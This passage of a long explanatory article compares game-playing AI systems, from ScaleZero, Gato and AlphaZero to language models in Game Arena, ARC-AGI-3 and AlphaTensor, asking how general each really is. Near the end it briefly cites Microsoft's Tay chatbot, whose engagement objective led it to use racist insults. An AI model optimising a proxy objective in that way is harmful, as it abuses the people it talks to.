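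Pu and colleagues back this up with a mathematical bound. If two games use a and b experts, have U of them in common, and would conflict by at most G on a single expert, the expected conflict is at most about

G · U / (a · b)

Two games that each use two experts and share one would have a quarter of the maximum. The bound holds only if the router has already learned to separate the games. Early in training it chooses almost at random, and the chance that eight games would all be assigned to different experts is about 1 in 400. With 26 games and eight experts, some games must share an expert, and the paper's bound for random routing guarantees no reduction, so the case for experts rests mainly on the measurements.

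### ScaleZero on 48 tasks

Pu and colleagues tested the resulting system, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games, 18 control tasks (such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk) and four text adventures. In each group, they compared one ScaleZero network trained on all the group's tasks with separate UniZero networks for each task.

| Tasks | Measure | ScaleZero, joint | UniZero, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
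| 26 Atari games | Mean, % of human | 39 | 38 |
| 26 Atari games | Median, % of human | 16 | 21 |
| 18 control tasks | Mean score, out of 1,000 | 770 | 787 |
| 18 control tasks | Median score, out of 1,000 | 887 | 875 |
| Acorncourt | Points | 10 | 10 |
| Omniquest | Points | 10 | 10 |
| Detective | Points | 280 | 295 |
| Zork I | Points | 44 | 44 |

An ordinary UniZero network trained on all 26 Atari games scored a mean of 31% and a median of 16%. The experts therefore reversed the loss in the mean from joint training, but not the loss in the median. The improvement was especially large in Seaquest. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that interference still hurts performance in some games, such as Private Eye.

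The ScaleZero paper presents its network's higher median on the control tasks as a sign of robust general performance. The separate networks scored higher on 11 of the 18 tasks, ScaleZero scored higher on five, and two were ties. Most of the differences are small and come from only two training runs, so it is fair to call the results about equal.

ScaleZero matched the specialists, but neither system played the Atari games well overall. Half of the scores were no higher than 16% of the human tester's, because both systems had only a few hundred thousand steps of play. MuZero reached its far higher median with vastly more play. If competence means playing at least as well as the human tester, ScaleZero lacks single-agent generality over these 26 games. Nobody has yet shown that the same method would work with the amount of training that made MuZero superhuman.

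The 48 tasks also did not share one set of weights, because each of the three groups had its own model. Pu and colleagues list training on all three groups together as future work. Within a group, every task had its own heads, and each control task also had its own input layers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the text-game model used experts. One list of settings gives none, but the parameter counts imply that it had them. ScaleZero was tested only on tasks it had trained on, so the results don't measure how well it would play a new game.

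Joint training saved storage but took more computing time. The Atari model has 366 million weights, about a third of the 1.14 billion in 26 separate UniZero networks. It trained for about six days on eight A100 processors, or about 48 processor-days. The separate networks each trained for seven hours on one processor, or less than eight processor-days in total.

Pu and colleagues used a method related to elastic weight consolidation to bring ScaleZero to the specialists' level on the control tasks with 28.5% less play. They first trained the whole network, then froze those weights and added small sets of new ones in stages for the tasks that were still unsolved. They stopped training on a task once the network reached its target score. Freezing protects old skills more strictly than a penalty does, but the network grows with each set of new weights.

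### One agent or a learned switch?

ScaleZero's main benefit comes from keeping the games separate, so it might seem to be just a set of specialists with a switch that is learned in training rather than programmed.

ScaleZero only partly resembles a bundle of separate specialists. It has eight specialised experts for 26 Atari games, so some games must share an expert. The router also selects experts separately for each input in each layer, so a single game can use different experts. All the games share the image encoder, a ninth expert and the transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different moments. Deleting the shared expert would presumably hurt every game, unlike deleting one specialist from a bundle. A more informative experiment would delete the specialised experts one at a time and record which games got worse.

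The heads are more like an ordinary switch than the experts are, because something outside the network has to select the right heads for the game being played. The heads hold 81.5 million of the Atari model's weights. ScaleZero would have no heads for a 27th game, so it could not play that game at all without new heads and more training.

It is harder to establish whether the sharing helps. Pu and colleagues take the higher Atari mean as a sign that training on one game helps with others, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence for that, especially with a lower median. The joint model was also more than eight times as large as any single specialist, though much smaller than all of them together. Separating transfer from capacity would require a test that matched data and total size. For now, ScaleZero is best described as one agent with partly separate skills. It has shown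 that many games can share a network with little loss in performance, but not that sharing improves performance much.

### Learning from specialists

Two systems from 2022 avoided much of the instability of joint reinforcement learning by imitating recorded play. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, DeepMind's Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks. The tasks included playing Atari games, navigating 3D environments, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks with a real robot arm, captioning images and holding conversations.

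Gato turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, the numbered units that language models process. A button press becomes a number from 0 to 1,023, the force at a robot's joint is rounded to one of 1,024 levels, and an image becomes a row of small patches. During training, the network predicts the next token wherever that token is text or an action, so one output layer serves every task. The researchers show Gato which task it faces by starting its input with part of a recording of another agent succeeding at that task.

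The recordings for the simulated control tasks came mostly from specialist agents, each trained on its own task by reinforcement learning. Gato was trained only on episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve. One practical way to get from a general algorithm to a single general agent, then, is to use general algorithms to train a specialist for every task and then train one network to copy them all. This still requires a separate training run for each specialist.

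Gato scored more than half as much as the specialist that supplied its examples on over 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play is 0. It reached or passed the average human score in 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on only 51 Atari games, and it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the specialists were also below human level. Training on many kinds of task hurt Gato's Atari play at this size, although the Atari-only network also had more practice, because Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training. Larger versions of Gato did better across its tasks, so Reed and colleagues expected that more weights would narrow the gap. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

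"A Generalist Agent" tested a smaller version of Gato on four tasks left out of the original training, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of them. The original training helped with pole balancing, robot assembly and 3D foraging, though for foraging, training on similar 3D tasks was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than any pretrained one, perhaps because Boxing looks so unlike the other data. Gato could not learn a new task from a demonstration alone because its memory was too short, since 1,024 tokens sometimes covered only a few moments of play.

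Fine-tuning worked well on the real robot. Gato's stacking examples had all shown a red block going onto a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations.

Reed and colleagues themselves distinguish the two kinds of generality, and cite MuZero's board-game results as an example of one network design with different weights for each task.

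Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one Google network on 41 Atari games. Their data covered the whole history of DQN's training on each game, from clumsy early play to its best. To learn from the bad play without imitating it, the network learns to predict the total score that will follow as well as the next action. When it plays, it samples a target score, favouring high ones, then chooses an action that fits that target.

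The network, which had 200 million weights, scored 126% of human level, while its training data averaged 101%. A network that only imitated the data did worse in 31 of the 41 games. Specialists trained on single games were stronger overall, but the multi-game network came closer to them than any other multi-game method tested. Larger versions of the network scored steadily higher.

The 126% figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores before averaging, so it can hide complete failures. In Bank Heist the network scored 5 points, while a multi-game agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 1,069. The network would score far lower on a worst-case measure.

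Lee and colleagues held out five games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They fine-tuned the network separately on each, using 1% of the recorded play available for that game, and it beat every other pretrained system in all five. The comparison without pretraining used a different algorithm, so it is hard to measure how much pretraining helped this network. That other algorithm did improve when it was pretrained on the 41 games, so some of what it learned there helped with the new games. They did not establish whether the network could play a new game without further training.

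### Agents for tasks they have never seen

DeepMind built XLand to study that kind of zero-shot transfer. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a large family of games in simulated 3D worlds, where a program generates the terrain, the objects, the players' goals and the mix of rivals and partners. Each agent receives a description of its goal as input. With its weights frozen, the trained agent scored some reward in every test task that a person could solve, and it did well at hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which was in its training.

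Earning some reward is a low bar for competence. The tasks also had a lot in common, since the agent always had the same body, controls and physics, and its goals came in the same format. As with KataGo, the designers made the variation part of the input. The agent could not take a chess position as input.

Its successor, AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), could also learn during a test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training it on a vast range of XLand tasks, with several attempts at each and a memory of earlier attempts. Its weights stay fixed on a new task, but it can try something, remember the result and do better next time. AdA adapted to held-out tasks about as quickly as people did. Among these systems, it is the clearest example of one set of weights handling new tasks, although all the tasks were set in XLand.

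In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind trained one transformer on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, with the positions and moves written as text. It learned to evaluate moves and predict the position each one leads to. Tree search could then use the model's predictions instead of a simulator, as in MuZero, but with one set of weights for all four games. In another version, the model wrote out the search as text, listing moves and replies before choosing a move.

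With search, the model reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine. That is very strong for a network that plays four games, but well below Stockfish or AlphaZero. Like Gato, it relied on a specialist for training, learning to value chess moves from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from self-play. All four games were in its training data, so these results don't show how well it would play a fifth. Because it reads and writes text, though, a new game would not require new input layers or output heads, and the same is true of models that learn mainly from internet text.

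## General-purpose models as game players

A large language model can attempt any game that someone can describe in words. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini play chess with the same weights they use to write software.

### One training run for many tasks

Training has two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and other data, most of it produced by people. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

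L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is the record of a chess game and each move is treated as one token, a move that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while a move it gave 0.9 adds 0.11. This is the cross-entropy term from AlphaZero's loss, with a person's choice as the target instead of the result of a search. A model that lowers this loss over much of the internet learns the rules of chess, thousands of games and a lot of advice about openings, along with the other subjects people write about.

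The second stage is reinforcement learning on many tasks, such as mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. Models learn in this stage to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If y is the model's answer to the prompt for task g, and R is its score, training raises

J(θ) = average over tasks g of E[R(y, g)]

AlphaZero's training run for chess raised the expected score on a single game g, whereas every task used to train a general-purpose model changes the same parameters θ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits the company's work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). It reports leading results from this one model in computer use, software engineering, science and office work, and a score of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

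A general-purpose model's weights stay fixed after training, and the prompt describes each new task. The prompt serves the same purpose as KataGo's extra inputs for komi and rules, but it can be used to describe any rule in ordinary language. Most of the model's training data comes from people, whereas DeepMind's Gato learned most of its control tasks from data generated by specialist agents.

### Ten games with one set of weights

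In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, a platform on which language models play games against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, which featured eight models, according to Chessdom. A launch announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* described language models as playing games "not very well atm". *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models from about that period. None could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

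*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tournaments between the leading models of February 2026. For each chess move, a model received the position and the previous moves as text. It had no tools and no list of legal moves, and it lost the game if it gave four unusable moves in a row. The same models also played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The table shows some of the results, with chess ratings on an Elo scale that sets the weakest model to 0 and poker results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets).

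| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

These models could all play both chess and poker, but how well a model ranked in one game was a poor guide to its rank in the other. The best chess player lost money at poker, while the model that won at poker came fourth in chess. In chess, the models played about equally well in the opening, and differences appeared in the middle of the game, where memorized openings help less. The weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as games went on.

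By November 2026 the suite had grown to ten games: chess, draughts, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, a version of Hex with hidden stones, bargaining, a team word game and a team coin-collecting game. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models from 147,015 matches, counting every game equally. Each model kept the same weights in every game, which satisfies the convention of freezing an agent before testing it on every task.

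| Model | Combined rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 228 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 |
| o3 | 165 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | 78 |

A 63-point rating lead, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's over Gemini 4 Argon, corresponds to winning about 59% of the points in games between them. Carbon was also at or near the top in all six skill categories, including planning, reasoning about hidden information and using language. Most other models were more uneven across categories. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal combined ratings, but Opus 5 won their matches at every board game except chess, and Sol won at poker and bargaining. Eleven of the 39 models have no poker results, so the combined ratings do not all cover the same games.

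These ratings compare language models only with each other. The top-rated model could still play at a beginner's level, so the ratings can't show whether any model reaches a given level of skill.

### Measured against chess engines

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) provides such an outside measurement for three general-purpose models. Each model, with its reasoning effort set to high, played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths. The researchers converted the results to the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. Their own system, Queen, combines a small language model with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports the paper's rating for the Leela network itself.

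| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| Leela network | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

A player rated d points below an opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 786 points below the Leela network, so it would expect about one point from 93 games. Thirty-two games leave an uncertainty of roughly 100 points or more in either direction, so the order of Gemini and Sol could be chance, but the gap to Leela could not.

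A rating of 2,201 is far above an ordinary club player's and anything language models managed in 2025. It is still well below a specialised network's, and full engines are even stronger. Stockfish has passed 3,700, according to Chessdom, though ratings from different lists are not directly comparable. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that language models play by pattern recognition rather than brute-force calculation. That cannot be the whole reason for the gap, because the Leela network plays at close to superhuman level without searching ahead.

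Newer models may have closed part of the gap. Gemini 4 Carbon is about 200 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in the combined ratings, but adding 200 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's chess rating of 2,201 would not give a sound estimate of Carbon's chess strength. The combined ratings average over ten games, and all 39 models fall within about 350 points, while the best and worst models in the February chess tournament were 1,325 points apart. Carbon's lead in chess alone could therefore be much larger than 200 points, or smaller.

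ChessBench (July 2026) gives a much less favourable account. It measures how reliably a model keeps track of the board, and estimates that anyone who knows the rules would score close to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810 and o3 0.716. ChessBench describes the resulting play as novice level, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of 2,201 for the same Gemini model. Differences in how the two tests handle illegal moves may explain much of the disagreement, since ChessBench also found that play improves sharply when something outside the model keeps track of the board.

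Chess is the only one of AlphaZero's three games in the Game Arena suite, so the suite doesn't measure how well these models play Go or shogi.

### Games without instructions

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, so chess is a poor test of how they handle something new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games introduced in March 2026 (Chollet, 2026), is a better test. The games come with no instructions and use no language or specialised knowledge. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. People could solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1%.

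Scores stayed below 1% through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but then inferred from it a wrong theory of how the game worked.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with two harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and its actions back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations.

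| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again with a provider adapter. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, and each level's median includes only those who finished it.

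Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to crediting the model with the higher score. The harness does matter, since the table shows that Astra did better with it at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. But the adapter supplied memory but no knowledge of any game, and it was the same for every game. The standard harness also stores notes, so the 62.7% score depends on software as well as the model too. Both scores come from one set of weights playing many unfamiliar games, with slightly different software counted as part of the agent.

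DeepMind's AdA had also adapted to new tasks with fixed weights, but only inside XLand. Astra's result covers games that other people designed. The test games were new to the model, although OpenAI had six months and a set of public examples to learn the format from. The result is therefore strong evidence for what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation and somewhat weaker evidence for the developer-aware kind. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that all the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

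Astra kept unusually compact notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game. One short line could record the positions of the moving parts, and another the sequence of changes to make. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes this as the kind of explicit symbolic model he has long recommended. He considers its robustness the key unknown and expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

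### Playing through a keyboard and mouse

Most video games run in real time, and they rarely come with a text description of the screen. *Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent built on a model trained on images and text. The agent sees the screen and acts by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys. Because nearly every computer game accepts those actions, ByteDance could train one set of weights on recordings from more than 500 games.

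A network trained to copy human play in this form can predict most actions correctly just by copying the last one. More than 90% of actions repeat the one before, since a player walking forward holds the same key down. The researchers therefore halved the training weight of each successive repetition, so five identical actions in a row count for 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. In a test on recorded play, this lowered overall accuracy from 59% to 47% but raised accuracy on changes of action from 12% to 39%. The agent also completed more tasks when it played.

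In Minecraft, which was in its training data, the agent followed written instructions better than earlier agents did:

| Minecraft tasks | Best earlier agent | Game-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 42% | 72% |
| Crafting through menus | 37% | 55% |
| Combat | 32% | 66% |

The Dreamer algorithm had trained agents to collect diamonds in Minecraft, but a Dreamer agent completed only 3% of the tasks in the top row, which were outside its speciality.

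The researchers also tested Game-TARS on games it had not trained on. On four browser games, they compared its best result from five attempts with the best result from at least four people who were new to the games. It beat the people at a jumping game and a flying game, and was competitive in the other two. The games paused while the model chose its actions but not for the people, which might have given it an advantage in the faster games. In ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, it outscored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every map.

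*Game-TARS* also has better evidence of transfer between games than ScaleZero's one-point gain on Atari. Adding 200 billion tokens of play from other games to the training data raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. More training of any kind might account for some of the improvement, but the material from outside Minecraft clearly did not lower the success rate.

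DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, takes a similar approach and uses Gemini as its core model. It too controls 3D games by keyboard and mouse, and it can follow instructions in some games it did not train on, such as the Viking survival game ASKA.

### When a language model writes the simulator

In all the results so far, apart from Queen's, the language model chose the moves itself. It can also write a program that chooses them. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out the method:

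1. The language model receives the rules of a game in ordinary language, along with records of some play.
2. It writes a simulator of the game in the programming language Python. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that such a simulator needs. They give the legal moves, the position after each move, whose turn it is, what each player can see and the final rewards.
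3. The researchers check the simulator's predictions against records of random play.
4. The language model writes a function that estimates how good a position is. For games with hidden information, it also writes one that guesses the hidden part from what a player has seen.
5. Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to choose moves.

Nobody trains a network for the new game. The search resembles AlphaZero's, but written code replaces both the programmers' simulator and the trained value network. A person can read and correct the code, unlike MuZero's learned dynamics function.

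According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), search with generated code played a set of new board games better than the same kind of language model choosing moves directly. The paper found the same at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. It also shows that the search can lose even when its simulator passes the check in step 3, because accuracy on random play does not guarantee good play. Suppose a chess simulator handled everything correctly except pawn promotion. Random games contain few promotions, so the simulator would look almost perfect. But a strong opponent would reach endgames in which promotion decides the result, and the search would misjudge them.

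This system is a general game player like those that have competed since the 2000s, because it takes a game's rules as input, but it can read rules written in English. It also writes its own simulator for each game, whereas AlphaZero's programmers had to supply one.

Agents also began to work this way on ARC-AGI-3, where they first had to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. Tycho can write its theory of a game as a program, try to prove that program wrong, and pass it to another component for planning. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, Astra built a separate set of tools for every game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added three more for fighting, predicting patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

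### Does the agent have the skill of its tools?

A language model that passes every chess position to Stockfish would play chess like Stockfish. Whether that would make the model good at chess depends on why one is asking.

The case for counting a model's tools as part of the player is that the combined system wins. An accountant's clients judge the work the same way, without discounting the help of a spreadsheet. Morris and colleagues would judge capabilities, not the process behind them, and the convention of freezing an agent before testing it allows any internal parts, provided the tools are frozen along with the weights. A rule that excluded tools would also be hard to apply, because GPT-6 Astra's notes and AlphaZero's tree search are both outside the weights.

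On the other hand, a rating should measure the thing it rates. If Gemini and GPT both called Stockfish, they would both have Stockfish's rating. They would lose that skill whenever the engine was unavailable, as it would have been in Game Arena's February tournaments. Nor could the rating be used to predict how either model would do at a game for which nobody has built an engine. ARC Prize takes this view of the programs Astra wrote for itself. It describes those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no such help.

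Queen's specialist is inside the network, and the language model reads its internal representations instead of its chosen moves. Bhaskar and colleagues trained an early version without the Leela network, giving the language model the board as text. It was rated 514, compared with 1,782 for the same version with Leela. The researchers report 514 for players that lost all 32 games, so the number itself means little. Novaknown concludes that the language model had learned to put an engine's judgement into words.

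The same experiment also showed that including Leela, a superhuman chess network, was not enough to make the system play well. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept Leela but left out the lessons that taught the language model to read it, such as listing the pieces on a row or the moves that give check, the system also rated 514. Seven further rounds of training, in which the model analysed positions a few moves ahead and learned from its own corrected analysis, raised the full version's rating from 1,782 to 2,697. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, so although Queen's skill depends on Leela's, it is not simply a copy.

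Building a specialist is a stronger claim to skill than calling one. An agent that calls Stockfish is the bundle of specialists from earlier, with a language model as the switch, and it has nothing to offer when a new game arrives. An agent that reads the rules and writes its own player does. With p for that player, its claim is:

∃θ ∀g ∈ G ∃p such that an agent with weights θ builds p from a description of g, and C(p, g)

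All the games share one θ, but each has its own p, much as DiscoRL used one learning rule to train many agents. If p counts as part of the agent, the agent is competent at every game in G. If p is a separate product, the agent has a different and arguably more valuable ability, which Chollet would call intelligence rather than skill. In both cases, the agent does work that AlphaZero's researchers did by hand.

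The same reasoning would apply to a coding agent that ran AlphaZero's whole method for each new game. The main reason for not counting AlphaZero's training system as one agent was that it needed people to move it between games, and the coding agent would remove that need. Each new game would still need its own training run.

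## What DeepMind claimed for AlphaZero and MuZero, and how the claims fared

From the start, DeepMind presented AlphaZero and MuZero as steps toward AI that could solve problems outside games. Its claims about the training method have fared differently from its claims about the trained players.

### The claims, 2017 to 2020

In the AlphaZero preprint of December 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that chess engines "cannot be generalised to other problems without significant human effort". They presented AlphaZero as a "fully generic algorithm" that could reach superhuman performance "across many challenging domains", but their experiments covered only three board games.

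A year later, DeepMind announced the *Science* paper on its website. The article, DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (2018), ends with three larger claims:

- AlphaZero's results are evidence that "a single algorithm" can make discoveries in many different settings.
- AI systems often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks", and AlphaZero's mastery of three games is "an important step towards overcoming this problem".
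- The results give DeepMind confidence in its mission to create "general purpose learning systems" that will one day help solve important scientific problems.

Silver was more modest when he spoke to reporters that week. VentureBeat quotes him describing AlphaZero as the next step toward a general-purpose system that would learn "to play many different games".

The claims for MuZero were about the algorithm. In their 2020 article, Schrittwieser and colleagues called it "a significant step forward in the pursuit of general-purpose algorithms". They wrote that its ideas "may pave the way" to robotics, industrial systems and other messy settings where nobody can write down the rules. The MuZero paper hedges similarly, with "potentially paving the way".

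### "System", "program" and "algorithm"

DeepMind used these words almost interchangeably. The preprint calls AlphaGo Zero a "program" in its abstract and an "algorithm" in its introduction. The 2018 announcement and an undated page on the company's website, Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, vary more:

| Phrase | Where it appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "a single system" | Opening of the 2018 announcement | The training method, since there were three networks |
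| "the fully trained systems" | Match results in the same announcement | The separately trained players |
| "a single algorithm" | End of the same announcement | The training method |
| "AlphaZero's neural network" | Undated page | Three networks |
| "powerful, general AI systems" | Undated page | Unclear |

DeepMind's 2018 announcement disclosed that AlphaZero started with an untrained network for each game. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. But "a single system that taught itself" three games sounds like one player with three skills. The phrase is accurate if "system" means the algorithm, but false if it means a trained player.

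### Praise and two different doubts

The editors of *Science* titled their summary of the AlphaZero paper "One program to rule them all" and called the program's ability to adapt to various game rules a notable step toward a general game-playing system. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero was "not limited to just one function". Inside Science's *A Computer Might One Day Beat Humans at All Their Own Games* (2018) reported that researchers thought the work could help lead to programs that master any game, and perhaps other human tasks.

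"Adapt" overstates what AlphaZero does, which is to start again from random weights for each game. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, objected on the day of the announcement that the network that plays chess does not play Go. He was right, as DeepMind's own paper confirms. His objection applies to DeepMind's claim about slightly modified tasks, though arguably not to its claim of a general algorithm. The textbook *Learning to Play* calls the general learning architecture remarkable and adds that "strict transfer learning was not achieved".

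"I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily," says Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*. "Games are a very, very unusual thing." The article first appeared in February 2018, so he was responding to the preprint.

One reason for his doubt is that games come with an objective function, a formula that scores the result. A chess program gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey every law and give the right weight to human life, and someone has to turn all of that into a number. Domingos's example of a poor choice is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose objective was to engage people. It learned to use racist insults, which engaged people well, and Microsoft withdrew it within a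 day.

Other researchers in the same article worried about the reliance on simulators. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, pointed out that all the successes were in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that a perfect model of an environment is very different from a learned one, especially when reality is complex.

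MuZero addressed part of this within two years. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. But MuZero still learned by playing millions of games on a computer, and a robot arm cannot practise on that scale. MuZero's results also do not address Domingos's problem of choosing the score.

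### Matrix multiplication as a game

The best test of whether the algorithm could discover knowledge elsewhere was *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), which used AlphaZero's method to look for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). Neural networks and scientific programs multiply matrices constantly. The schoolbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, because it adds and subtracts some of the numbers first.

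The DeepMind researchers turned the search for such methods into a game for one player. The game starts with a three-dimensional block of 0s and 1s, T, which records which products of entries belong in each entry of the answer. On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w. The first two lists determine how to combine the entries of each matrix before multiplying, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. The move then subtracts that product's contribution from the block:

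Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − u ⊗ v ⊗ w, starting from S₀ = T

The expression u ⊗ v ⊗ w stands for the block whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ. The player loses a point for every move and tries to reach a block containing only zeros. If it gets there in R moves, the subtraction proves that those moves are a correct method with R multiplications. A seven-move game for 2 × 2 matrices therefore gives a method with as few multiplications as Strassen's.

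AlphaTensor, the agent that plays this game, keeps AlphaZero's cycle of searching, playing and fitting. The researchers rebuilt much of the rest:

- Most interesting cases have more than a trillion possible moves, so the search considers only a sample of them.
- A transformer designed for these three-dimensional blocks replaces AlphaZero's convolutional network.
- The network also learns from artificial examples. Finding the moves that solve a given block is very hard, but it is easy to choose the moves first and add up their contributions, which gives a block with a known solution.
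- Each game starts from a randomly chosen, mathematically equivalent version of the block, so that the games vary more.

Fawzi and colleagues report that these additions made AlphaTensor substantially better than a plain AlphaZero agent. Training on a mixture of artificial examples and the agent's own games worked much better than training on either alone. DeepMind had made AlphaZero more generic by no longer using Go's symmetries, but AlphaTensor reversed that trend by relying on the symmetries of one particular problem.

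| Multiplication | Schoolbook method | Best known before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 by 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The method with 47 multiplications works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, it was the first improvement in 50 years on using Strassen's method twice. The reduction grows with the size of the matrices, because a program can treat blocks of a large matrix as single numbers. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes six rounds of this, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁶ to 47⁶, or by about 22%.

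AlphaTensor also came closer than AlphaZero to being one agent for many tasks. A single agent trained on all matrix sizes up to 5, and Fawzi and colleagues found that sharing what it learned between sizes improved its overall performance. These tasks are closely related, though, as are the many forms of Go that KataGo plays.

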